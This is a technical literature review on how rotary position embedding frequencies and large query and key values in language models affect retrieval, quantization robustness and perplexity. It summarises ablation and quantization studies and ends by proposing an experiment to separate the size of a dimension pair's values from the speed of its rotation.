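Small errors also compound over a long calculation, as in the disruption experiment. If each step of a five-step problem succeeds 94% as often as before, the score falls to about 75% of its original value. The same 6% loss on the Sports questions, where the intact Llama-3-8B scored 45 points above chance, would lower the score by about 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions. GPTQ could therefore have harmed both kinds of task equally and still produced the reported pattern.

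### Large channels in the key cache

Key-cache quantization is a closer test because it rounds the keys themselves. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. In *KIVI*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that a few fixed channels of the cached keys were very large in Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B, while the values had no such pattern. Jonasson notes that large rotary pairs may require storing the key cache at higher precision.

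Liu and colleagues compared two ways of grouping key entries to share a rounding step. Per-token grids group 32 entries of one token's key, so a large channel makes rounding coarser for the other entries in its group. Per-channel grids group the entries of one dimension at 32 successive tokens, so a large channel affects only itself. With 2-bit keys, the error in the attention weights of Llama 2 13B was nearly five times as large with per-token grids as with per-channel grids. *Dual-QK* (2026) describes another solution, which converts queries and keys to new coordinates, keeps one key channel at 16 bits and ignores that channel when choosing the step for the others.

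The table shows the scores that Liu and colleagues measured with 16-bit keys and values, with 2-bit keys on per-channel grids, and with 2-bit keys on per-token grids. Both 2-bit versions also store the values in 2 bits, on per-token grids. CoQA consists of questions about a passage in the prompt. TruthfulQA consists of general questions about common misconceptions, and its score here measures how closely the answer's wording matches reference answers.

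| Model | CoQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.9 / 59.1 / 39.9 | 30.8 / 33.1 / 18.3 | 13.5 / 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.4 / 63.5 / 52.9 | 29.5 / 28.6 / 25.0 | 22.7 / 12.2 / 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 / 61.7 / 54.6 | 30.5 / 29.6 / 25.9 | 38.4 / 26.5 / 5.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 59.8 / 43.9 / 25.7 | 23.2 / 20.8 / 0.9 | 4.6 / 1.3 / 0.5 |

If coarse keys mainly harmed the use of context, CoQA scores should fall much more than TruthfulQA scores. With per-token grids, Llama 2 13B kept 80% of its CoQA score and 85% of its TruthfulQA score, and Llama 2 7B kept 62% and 59%. Falcon lost nearly all of its TruthfulQA score and just over half of its CoQA score. TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of recall because the model has to write a sentence, and garbled wording lowers the score even if the model can recall the fact. Still, none of these models lost much more on CoQA than on TruthfulQA.

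GSM8K scores fell far more than either, but not only because of the large channels. The finished KIVI method uses per-channel grids and also keeps up to 128 of the most recent tokens at full precision. This raised Llama 2 13B's GSM8K score from 12.2 to 20.8, close to the original 22.7. Much of the loss therefore came from storing recent tokens, which include the model's own intermediate steps, at low precision.

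KIVI also reads the prompt with exact keys and rounds them only for later use. A one-word answer follows directly from reading the prompt, so it hardly depends on the rounded keys, which is why Liu and colleagues avoid multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. In such a system, scores would fall more on GSM8K than on yes/no questions even if rounded keys harmed all tasks equally.

A retrieval test shows more directly what happens when only the largest entries survive. In *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, Gupta and Li (2026) hid 16 six-digit codes in prompts of 16,384 tokens and asked for one of them. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right code a higher probability than any of the other 15, so unusable replies could not affect the result. With its full cache, Qwen2.5-1.5B found 186 of 192 codes. With 2-bit keys and 4-bit values, it found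 158 on per-channel grids but only 10 on per-token grids, compared with the 12 expected from guessing.

In the per-token version, the divisor in the step formula is 1 at 2 bits, so the step equals the key's largest entry, and every entry less than half that size becomes zero. This keeps the largest entries and removes most of the others, and the model can no longer retrieve anything. Large key values are therefore not enough for retrieval without the ordinary ones. The two versions also use different grids. The per-channel grid has four levels fitted to the actual range, while the per-token grid has only three, centred on zero.

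The damage also varies greatly between models. Gupta and Li measured how often a larger model accepted the tokens that a smaller one proposed. On per-token grids, the acceptance rate was 31 percentage points higher with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values than with 4-bit keys and 8-bit values when Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the tokens, but only about 1 point higher when Llama-3.2-3B did. They did not measure the large channels in either model, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

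*Kitty* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the precision of the large channels matters in itself. Each channel had its own quantization grid, so large channels could not make their neighbours' grids coarser. The method ranks the key channels by average magnitude and stores the largest in 4 bits and the rest in 2. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in percent. MATH is the algebra part of a mathematics test, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

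| Storage of the cache | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 94.8 | 88.3 | 40.7 |
| 2 bits | 89.1 | 47.3 | 32.2 |
| 2 bits, first 32 tokens exact | 89.7 | 74.9 | 36.0 |
| The same, with the largest 12.5% of key channels in 4 bits | 93.6 | 85.1 | 39.4 |
| The same, with the largest 25% of key channels in 4 bits | 94.3 | 88.1 | 40.9 |

Storing the first 32 tokens exactly recovered two thirds of the loss on MATH. These tokens usually include the attention sink, so the recovery fits the idea that a model needs an intact sink, although they also contain part of the prompt's worked examples. Raising the precision of the largest channels recovered most of the remaining loss, and doing the same for randomly chosen channels helped less. This is the best evidence from quantization that large key channels matter. But the protected group was a quarter of the channels, or 32 in a 128-dimensional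 head, and at most 25 can exceed the threshold for a massive value, so the group must include ordinary channels.

Xia and colleagues did not test retrieval or simple factual recall. GPQA comes closest to a knowledge test, since it requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. Guessing on GPQA would score about 25%, and plain 2-bit storage cut the model's margin above that by roughly half, from 15.7 to 7.2 points, while GSM8K lost only 6%. GPQA scores varied by about three points between runs, and the model reasoned at length before answering, so the drop may not reflect a loss of stored facts. But coarse keys did lower performance on a task that relies heavily on knowledge from training.

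## Zeroing low-frequency dimensions in the heads that retrieve from context

Jin and colleagues selected entries by size and disrupted every head. In two other experiments, researchers selected dimensions by rotation speed and changed only the heads that retrieve information from the prompt. In both experiments, removing slow dimensions ruined retrieval, while removing fast ones did little harm. In one of the two, removing the dimensions with the largest query weights also did no harm, which seems to contradict Jin and colleagues.

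### Why fast pairs fail at long range

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, expect the fast dimensions to be useless for finding a distant token. They reason that an answer can be anywhere in a long prompt, and that over long distances a fast pair of dimensions may have turned by any angle. The pair therefore raises the attention score at some distances and lowers it at others, whatever the query and key contain.

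With a width of 128, a base of 10,000 and all distances up to 2,048 tokens equally likely, pair 63 can contribute up to 99.8% of |q||k| on average, pair 32 about 7%, and pair 0 less than 0.1%.

Chiang and Yogatama tested the idea on a toy attention model with 128 dimensions. It learned a query, a key and a value for each of 1,000 items. In each trial it was given 128 of the keys, at positions up to 2,048, and had to retrieve an item's value from that item's query. When RoPE rotated the keys, training made the fast dimensions smaller. Removing the fastest few barely changed the loss, but removing the slowest few increased it greatly. The same model without RoPE showed neither pattern.

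The toy task consists only of matching content, so supporting an attention sink cannot be why training on it favours slow dimensions. Matching content over varying distances can explain this. But the experiment did not produce massive values. The average magnitudes that Chiang and Yogatama plot all lie between about 0.6 and 1.3, far from a fivefold excess.

### Masking fast and slow dimensions

In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had correlated individual dimensions with a head's ability to capture long-distance dependencies. Chiang and Yogatama went further by removing dimensions from three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B). In their main task, the model receives 20 documents and a question that only one of them answers.

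They first estimated how much each head uses each dimension. For every head, they trained a mask u that multiplies the query's 128 entries by numbers between 0 and 1. Training minimised

(squared change in the head's output) + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₂₈)/128

The second term pushes the mask towards zero, so a dimension keeps a high score only if the head's output depends on it. Slow dimensions had higher scores on average in all three models. Removing every dimension with a score below 0.5 changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

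A dimension can affect a head's output without helping the model answer, so they also set fixed groups of dimensions to zero, only in retrieval heads. They identified these heads by how much attention goes from the question and answer to the documents and instruction. The table gives accuracy in percent. For OLMo-2 32B, the question-answering score covers only prompts with the answer in the first document.

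| Model and task | Intact | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 16 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passkey | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 59.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passkey | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.8 | 72.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
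| OLMo-2-7B, questions | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, GSM8K | 64.6 | 61.6 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, questions | 78.0 | 79.1 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 21.8 |

Masking slow dimensions lowered scores much more than masking fast ones in every model. Masking the fastest 16 slightly raised the question-answering score in the three smaller models. The only substantial loss from masking fast dimensions was in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 9 points on GSM8K.

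In two of the three smaller models, the effect of masking depended on how far the answer was from the question. With the slowest 16 dimensions masked, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, furthest from the question, but rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when it was in the last. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 points when the answer was in the first document and 1 point when it was in the last. This fits the hypothesis, because faster pairs can still match content over a short distance. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

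The GSM8K results fit the hypothesis less well, because the problems are short. Chiang and Yogatama's preprint, which did not include GSM8K, concluded that the slow dimensions are crucial for long-distance attention and less so over short distances. The published version adds GSM8K and describes them as crucial even for this task. Masking only the slowest 16 dimensions nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's ability to solve the problems. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the damage, although small errors also compound over the several steps each problem requires.

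It is unclear which pairs Chiang and Yogatama masked. They note that software reorders the dimensions and say they assume an order from fast to slow, but they ran the models in the Transformers library, which uses the split-half layout. If they sorted the dimensions first, the last 32 are both halves of pairs 48 to 63. If they used the stored order, the last 32 are dimensions 96 to 127, which hold one half of each pair from 32 to 63. Bayram lists sorting by frequency as an improvement on their method, which suggests they used the stored order. But Chiang and Yogatama also report that query weights increase across the width of a head, which suggests they sorted, since a plot in stored order would drop back at dimension 64.

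The first dimensions are fast and the last are slow in either order, so the main contrast holds, but the order matters for massive values. The dominant pair in Llama 3 8B is on average near pair 43, which occupies dimensions 43 and 107. If Llama-3.1-8B is similar, masking in sorted order would have missed this pair, and masking in stored order would have removed one of its two dimensions.

### Which heads count as retrieval heads

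Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the usual definition. They hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model to repeat it. For each word the model writes, a head scores a hit if its highest attention weight falls on that same word inside the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is

number of distinct tokens hit / number of tokens in the hidden sentence

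A head that hits 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu, Wang and colleagues average the score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads exceeded this threshold in the models they studied. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, needle accuracy was 63.6% after removing the 20 highest-scoring heads and 94.7% after removing 20 random heads.

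The definition counts literal copying, so it can miss heads that convey a passage's meaning in other words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead measures how much attention goes from a question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. Chiang and Yogatama use a looser criterion that counts attention to any document, whether or not it contains the answer, and selects heads that score above 0.5. They may have masked many heads that do not retrieve answers, which could explain part of the damage on GSM8K.

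Bayram used a faster version of the copying test that needs only one pass through the model, and found 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 60 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B. A stricter copying score often selects different heads. Of the heads selected by either method, both selected 47% in OLMo-2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5.

### Bayram's needle test in OLMo-2

Bayram's needle is a five-character passphrase, and only an exact copy counts as correct. OLMo-2-7B always succeeded on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. The retrieval heads are necessary for this task, since silencing all 87 of them reduced recall to zero, while silencing 87 other heads did not lower it.

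Zeroing 16 dimensions in a single retrieval head had no effect, because the remaining heads could still retrieve the passphrase. Bayram therefore zeroed the same kind of dimension simultaneously in the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores. Each condition used the same 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens, with the passphrase in the middle. Bayram sorted the dimensions by frequency, so the slowest 16 are both dimensions of pairs 56 to 63. The last column of the table shows how far the fastest of the zeroed slow pairs rotates over the roughly 2,048 tokens between passphrase and question, calculated from OLMo-2's base of 500,000.

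| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall, slowest zeroed | Recall, random zeroed | Slow pairs zeroed | Largest turn (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 | 60 to 63 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 | 56 to 63 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 | 48 to 63 | 0.11 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 | 40 to 63 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 | 32 to 63 | 2.9 |

When the 16 slowest dimensions in the retrieval heads were zeroed, the model retrieved 23 fewer of the 200 passphrases. Across three random seeds, accuracy fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points, with little variation. Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions did no harm, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in non-retrieval heads of the same layers. The damage therefore depends on both which dimensions are zeroed and in which heads.

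Zeroing pairs 48 to 63 almost eliminated recall. The rotation angles of these slow dimensions make them much better suited to matching content than to encoding long-range position, the role Bayram gives them to explain the result. None of these pairs turns by more than 0.11 radians between the passphrase and the question. If a query and key point in the same direction, such a turn removes at most 0.6% of their product, so these pairs barely distinguish a token 100 places back from one 2,000 places back.

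The small angles also rule out distance suppression by these pairs as the explanation. The loss of an attention sink could still explain the damage. A retrieval head may attend to the first token when there is nothing to retrieve, and without its slow pairs it could spread that attention over the prompt. Disturbing slow pairs in non-retrieval heads was harmless, but that does not exclude this effect in retrieval heads. Measuring attention to the passphrase and to the first token after the zeroing would help settle this.

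### Other models and the number of heads

The same treatment had a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in 30 heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.31, averaged over three seeds. Zeroing fast, random or large-weight dimensions made little difference. The control in non-retrieval heads lowered average recall to 0.92, a slightly larger drop than in OLMo-2. In a run with prompts of 8,192 tokens, recall fell to 0.22, compared with 0.28 at 4,096 tokens with the same heads and seed. Longer prompts put the passphrase further away, but they also contain more tokens that compete with it.

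Zeroing a few dimensions did more damage in Qwen2.5-7B than switching off whole heads. Recall averaged 0.58 over prompts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens with all 58 retrieval heads silenced, but it was 0.31 at 4,096 tokens with 16 dimensions zeroed in only 30 heads. The comparison is rough because the prompt lengths differ. A silenced head adds nothing to the hidden state, while a head with damaged queries still copies information, possibly from the wrong place. This interference, rather than the loss of a useful signal, may cause some of the damage in such experiments, including that of Jin and colleagues.

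The effect on recall depends heavily on the number of heads modified. The table shows how recall changed as Bayram zeroed low-frequency dimensions in an increasing share of the detected retrieval heads.

| Model | About 30% of heads | Half or more | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.045 | −0.585 (50%) | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.005 | −0.225 (62%) | −0.69 |

Mistral's recall did not appear to suffer when the low-frequency dimensions were zeroed in 30 of its retrieval heads, but it lost most of its recall when they were zeroed in all 97. An experiment that changes too few heads can therefore miss a large effect.

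Gemma-2-9B has heads of width 256, so Bayram zeroed 32 dimensions to keep the same proportion. Zeroing them in half the retrieval heads lowered recall by 0.195, and zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 0.45. Doing the same in the control heads made no difference. In Mistral, however, the control failed at first, because zeroing low-frequency dimensions in supposedly non-retrieval heads reduced recall to zero in one run and to 0.585 in another.

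Bayram traced this failure to the faster head detector. With heads chosen by the stricter copying score, zeroing half of Mistral's retrieval heads eliminated recall, and the control had no effect. Recall in Qwen2.5-7B also fell to zero with heads chosen this way, although only 14% of the heads in the new and original sets combined appeared in both. The effect sizes are therefore weak evidence of which model depends most on slow dimensions, but the direction was the same in all five models Bayram tested. Most of these additional runs used a single seed.

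### Perplexity and stored facts

Bayram also measured perplexity on ordinary text to check whether the low-frequency dimensions serve retrieval specifically. Zeroing 16 dimensions in 30 heads raised perplexity by 0.9% in OLMo-2, from 2.17 to 2.19, and by about 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. Bayram calls the effect retrieval-specific in OLMo-2 and retrieval-dominant in Qwen2.5.

Perplexity is an average, so it can hide severe damage to the predictions of a few words. Over a passage of 4,096 tokens, a rise of 0.9% would result if 16 tokens each became ten times less likely and all others stayed the same. The rise in Qwen2.5 would take about 170 such tokens. Few words in ordinary text may require retrieval, so a model could lose that ability almost completely with little change in perplexity. The OLMo-2 measurement also comes from the 16-dimension version, in which the model still found 88.5% of the passphrases.

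Neither study tested recall of stored facts directly, so neither can confirm the split between contextual and parametric tasks that Jin and colleagues report. Chiang and Yogatama's question-answering test comes closest. Its questions are derived from the public NaturalQuestions collection, and a 7B model should know some of the answers without any documents. The model could still give those answers if masking only cut it off from its prompt, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.6% with the slowest 32 dimensions masked. Either the masking also damaged recall or the model stopped producing usable answers. The instruction to use only the supplied documents may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain such a low score.

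Wu, Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence by removing whole retrieval heads from Mistral-7B. They tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of mostly factual knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives its accuracy in percent when it answers immediately and when it writes out its reasoning first.

| Task | Intact | 100 retrieval heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
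|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, immediate answer | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MMLU, written reasoning | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |

When the model answered immediately, removing retrieval heads did no more harm than removing random ones, which supports the idea that recalling stored facts does not depend on these heads. But when the model had to write out its reasoning, removing retrieval heads reduced its accuracy on the same test to chance. A longer answer refers back to the question and to its own earlier steps, so it needs retrieval whatever the source of the facts. This need could also explain some of the gap that Jin and colleagues found.

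To answer an MMLU question immediately, the model must also read the question and connect an option to its letter. It could still do this without its 100 strongest retrieval heads, so short-range use of the prompt must rely partly on other heads. Jin and colleagues disrupted those other heads as well.

### Large weights are not massive values

In OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights in each of the 30 heads left recall at 1.00. Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on a dimension's frequency, not its norm. Jin and colleagues found that replacing the largest query and key values ruins retrieval. The two findings are compatible because "largest" refers to query weights in Bayram's test and to the query and key values themselves in Jin and colleagues' test.

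Bayram ranked query dimensions by the sum of the absolute values in each dimension's row of learned weights. Massive values appear after those weights are multiplied by a hidden state, so a dimension with smaller weights can have a larger value. For example, the rows (3, −3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have sums of 6 and 2, but multiplying them by the hidden state (2, 2, 0, 1) gives 0 and 4.

Some models also change the values after this multiplication. Qwen2.5 adds a constant bias to each query and key dimension, and Cheng and colleagues found very large biases in its first layer. A ranking by weights ignores these biases. OLMo-2 normalises its queries and keys and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, which can enlarge a dimension with small weights or shrink one with large weights. In both models, the dimensions with the largest weights may be quite different from those with massive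 values.

Attention scores also depend on the key weights. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, notes that scaling down a rotary pair's query weights and scaling up its key weights by the same factor leaves every attention score unchanged. A pair could therefore move up or down in a ranking by query weights without any change in what the head does. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages very unequal scales but does not make query weights alone a reliable measure of importance.

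In Chiang and Yogatama's data, the size of a dimension's query weights is a weak measure of its usefulness. For slow dimensions, the correlation between the two across heads was 0.44 in Llama-3.1, 0.26 in OLMo-2 and 0.10 in Qwen2.5. For fast dimensions, it was negative in all three models. In Bayram's comparison of whole heads, retrieval heads had larger query weights than other heads in OLMo-2, smaller ones in Qwen2.5 and similar ones in the two Llama models.

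The dimensions with large weights could also appear unimportant because too few heads lost them. The 30 heads were only about 36% of the retrieval heads detected in OLMo-2. At a similar share, zeroing the slow dimensions had little effect on Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B, yet those dimensions proved essential once Bayram changed every retrieval head. Even in OLMo-2, zeroing the slow dimensions in 30 heads lowered recall by only 0.115, so Bayram's conclusion rests on the difference between 1.00 and 0.885. The difference was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B, but the biases make the weight ranking especially doubtful there.

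The number of heads an experiment changes matters more than whether it changes queries, keys or both. Jin and colleagues intervened throughout the model, not only in the heads that retrieve from context. Zeroing a dimension in the query removes its product with every key, so zeroing it in the keys as well has no further effect within that head.

### Large pairs and the pairs that retrieval needs

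Bayram's slow dimensions may not have included the largest pair. Llama 3 8B has the same base as OLMo-2, and its dominant pair is near pair 43 on average. If OLMo-2 is similar, zeroing 32 dimensions would miss it, and only zeroing 48 would include it. Recall had already fallen to 0.175 by then, which would mean that ordinary slow values are also essential. However, the average covers all heads, and the largest pair in a retrieval head may be slower.

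In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) measured each pair's importance by how much a head's attention weights change without it. They subtracted the pair's contribution from the head's scores, recalculated the softmax and rated the change from 0 to 1. A pair that adds the same amount to every score gets 0, however large it is. They ran this test on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using long book texts.

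In Qwen3-4B, heads with a strong tendency to retrieve depended mainly on dimension pairs that rotate more slowly than those in a certain low-frequency band, and slower pairs generally mattered more. Other heads relied more on the band itself and on faster pairs. In small models that Shi and colleagues trained, pairs in this band took 1.3 to 2 training lengths to complete a turn. Oka and colleagues proposed a formula for the pairs with the largest values, and a general version of it predicts 1.4 training lengths.

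In released models, the largest values occur in slower pairs than the formula predicts. The dominant pair takes about 3.4 training lengths per turn in Llama 2 7B and 5.7 in Llama 3 8B, which puts it among the slow pairs that matter for retrieval. If the formula's prediction always held, the pairs that retrieval needs would mostly be slower than the pairs with the largest values. Shi and colleagues measured changes in attention, not the sizes of the values or the loss of correct answers, so their results do not show whether the slow pairs with the largest values matter more than the other slow pairs.

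Large weights and slow rotation also tend to occur together in heads that match content. Bento calculated from the weights how much rotation changes a head's scoring. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, had very low values. The correlation between this measure and copying behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models. A low value means that the combined query and key weights lie mostly in dimension pairs that rotate little. Unlike a ranking of query weights, this measure does not change when weights shift between queries and keys. These results suggest that frequency and magnitude are hard to separate in the heads that matter here.

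Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Full Attention Strikes Back* that slow pairs carry the retrieval signal. They trained a projection that compresses each query and key in a retrieval head to 16 numbers, and it identified relevant tokens with more than 90% recall. This shows that a head needs little information to choose tokens. But the projection takes unrotated queries and keys and can combine all their dimensions, so the result doesn't show that this information lies in slow dimensions or in large values.

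### Separating size from speed

A better experiment would vary size and speed independently. For each retrieval head, researchers would measure the query and key lengths of every rotary pair on a set of prompts, after any bias and normalisation. They would then form four groups with the same number of complete pairs and zero one group at a time. The table gives the expected outcome on a needle test if only size or only speed mattered.

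| Pairs zeroed | Only size matters | Only speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and large | Recall falls | Recall falls |
| Slow and ordinary | Recall survives | Recall falls |
| Fast and large | Recall falls | Recall survives |
| Fast and ordinary | Recall survives | Recall survives |

The comparison between the two slow groups is the most practical, because released models have few large fast pairs outside heads that attend by position. The small models that Oka and colleagues trained with high bases could provide such pairs, because their largest pairs were not slow, but these models would first have to be tested for whether they can retrieve from context.

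The size of a pair's values and the speed of its rotation may both be proxies for how much the pair changes the attention weights. Researchers should therefore also measure each group's effect on attention, as Shi and colleagues do, and compare groups with equal effects. If equal changes in attention caused equal losses of recall, neither large values nor slow rotation would have a special role beyond their effect on attention.

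The experiment should cover all retrieval heads, selected with the stricter copying score, and then every head in the model. A second version should leave the first token's score unchanged, to separate damage to the attention sink from damage to content matching. Adding the matched questions about real and invented cities would test recall of stored facts under the same intervention.

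## Stopping the rotation while keeping the values

Overwriting a large query or key value removes everything its rotary pair does in a head, so it cannot separate the pair's use of content from its use of position. Stopping the pair's rotation is more selective because it keeps the large values. The pair then contributes |q||k| cos(α − β) at every distance, where α and β are the directions of the query and key before rotation. If the pair only matches content, stopping its rotation should do no harm and might help over long distances, where rotation gradually moves matching queries and keys out of alignment. If the rotation also helps limit attention to distant tokens or support the attention sink, stopping it should make the model worse.

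### Training without slow rotation

Barbero and colleagues call this method p-RoPE, where p is the fraction of pairs, counted from the fastest, that still rotate. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary RoPE, and p = 0 gives no position encoding. They proposed it because they expect slow pairs to carry content. They also proved, for a head with a single rotary pair, that rotation at any speed spoils a content match if the text is long enough.

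They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on 8,192-token texts from either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
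| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs gave the lowest perplexity on both datasets, even though the fastest pair in that quarter would have made 1.3 turns over a training text. The gains were only 0.5% and 0.01%, and stopping the fastest quarter also helped slightly on Wikipedia.

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, repeated the comparison in five model sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations helped slightly in all but the smallest model. At 217 million parameters, perplexity fell from 18.238 to 18.227, which is less than the typical variation between runs with different random seeds. Models trained without slow rotation therefore lose nothing measurable at these lengths, though a model trained with it could still depend on it.

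### Stopping the rotation in finished models

Oka and colleagues tested this by applying p-RoPE to trained models without retraining them, then measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text in windows of 4,096 tokens. The number in brackets in the table is the angle that the fastest of the stopped pairs would have turned over the window, calculated from each model's base. It indicates how much rotation the intervention removed.

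| Model | Average band | All pairs rotate | Slowest tenth stopped | Slowest quarter stopped | Slowest half stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 116.7 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 (60°) | 81.7 (235°) | over 100 (6.5 turns) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.5 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 (64°) | over 100 (235°) | over 100 (6.5 turns) |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 (2°) | 2.29 (12°) | 84.5 (332°) |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 (1°) | 6.22 (7°) | 7.46 (235°) |
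| Phi-3 Small | 36.7 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.1 (1°) | 46.4 (7°) | over 100 (235°) |

In the two Llama models, the damage starts when the pairs that stop rotating include the band. Llama 2's band is near pair 53, and perplexity barely changes when pairs 57 to 63 stop rotating but exceeds 100 when pairs 48 to 63 do. Llama 3's band is near pair 43, and stopping pairs 48 to 63 does little damage, but stopping pairs 32 to 63 does much more. Oka and colleagues conclude that the pairs slower than the band behave as if they had no position encoding and may contribute little to performance.

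The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is true only of the rotation. The model depends on the values in the slowest pairs, though hardly on their rotation. When Chiang and Yogatama zeroed the slowest 32 dimensions in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, passkey accuracy fell from 100% to 0. Oka and colleagues stopped the rotation of the slowest quarter of pairs in the same model, which may be the same 32 dimensions, and perplexity stayed at 2.29. Perplexity can stay low even when retrieval fails, but these pairs turn by 12 degrees or less, which is unlikely to matter much for matching content.

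Qwen3 is an exception because its band lies among the slowest quarter of pairs, and stopping that quarter changed nothing. The band turns by only about 4 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so the experiment removed almost no rotation from it and is weak evidence about what the band does over Qwen3's full context. More surprisingly, stopping half the pairs raised Qwen3's perplexity by only 20%, even though those pairs turn by up to 235 degrees, as much as the pairs that ruined Llama 2 when stopped.

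Phi-3 deviates in the opposite direction. Its perplexity jumps from 2.84 to 46 when the slowest tenth of its pairs, which are far from its band, stop rotating. Oka and colleagues attribute this to its block-sparse attention, which skips many pairs of tokens and so makes the model rely more on slow pairs for long-range position. But none of the stopped pairs turns by more than about 1 degree over the window. To move an attention score by 1, they would need a combined |q||k| of about 600, compared with 141 for the large pair in Gemma's apostrophe head. Perplexity also hardly changed when the stopped group grew from 7 pairs to 16. A fault in how the modified code handled this model would explain both observations better than a loss of positional information.

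### Whether the band carries only meaning

In the Llama tests, p-RoPE always stops a whole group of pairs. In Llama 2, the group that includes the band also includes pairs 48 to 52, which turn faster. In Llama 3, it also includes pairs 32 to 42, the fastest of which makes nearly a full turn. These faster pairs could account for all of the damage, so the results don't show that the band needs to rotate and therefore carries position.

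Gemma provides a cleaner test. If Oka and colleagues rounded as in Barbero and colleagues' code, the slowest tenth consists of pairs 115 to 127, which includes the band's average position. Stopping the rotation of that tenth raised perplexity by only 7%. In the small models that Oka and colleagues trained with a base equal to the training length, the band is also well inside the slowest tenth, near pair 60 of 64. Stopping that tenth changed perplexity from 19.6 to 20.2 at a training length of 512 tokens, from 20.1 to 20.2 at 1,024 and from 21.5 to 21.0 at 2,048. The band's own rotation therefore matters little in these models.

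The amount of rotation removed seems to explain the results at least as well as the position of the band. Removing about 60 degrees did little harm in Gemma and Llama 2, while removing 235 degrees severely damaged both. Llama 3.1 also fits this explanation, because its developers slowed the rotation of Llama 3's slower pairs to extend the context. Stopping half the pairs therefore removes less rotation, and perplexity rises only to 5.5 instead of 84.5. Qwen3 and Phi-3 are exceptions to both explanations.

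A band's function can also depend on rotation even if the band doesn't encode precise positions. For example, in Barbero and colleagues' vectors for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, at a distance of 4,000 tokens, rotation increases the start token's dot-product advantage over an ordinary token in pair 118 from about 110 to about 174.

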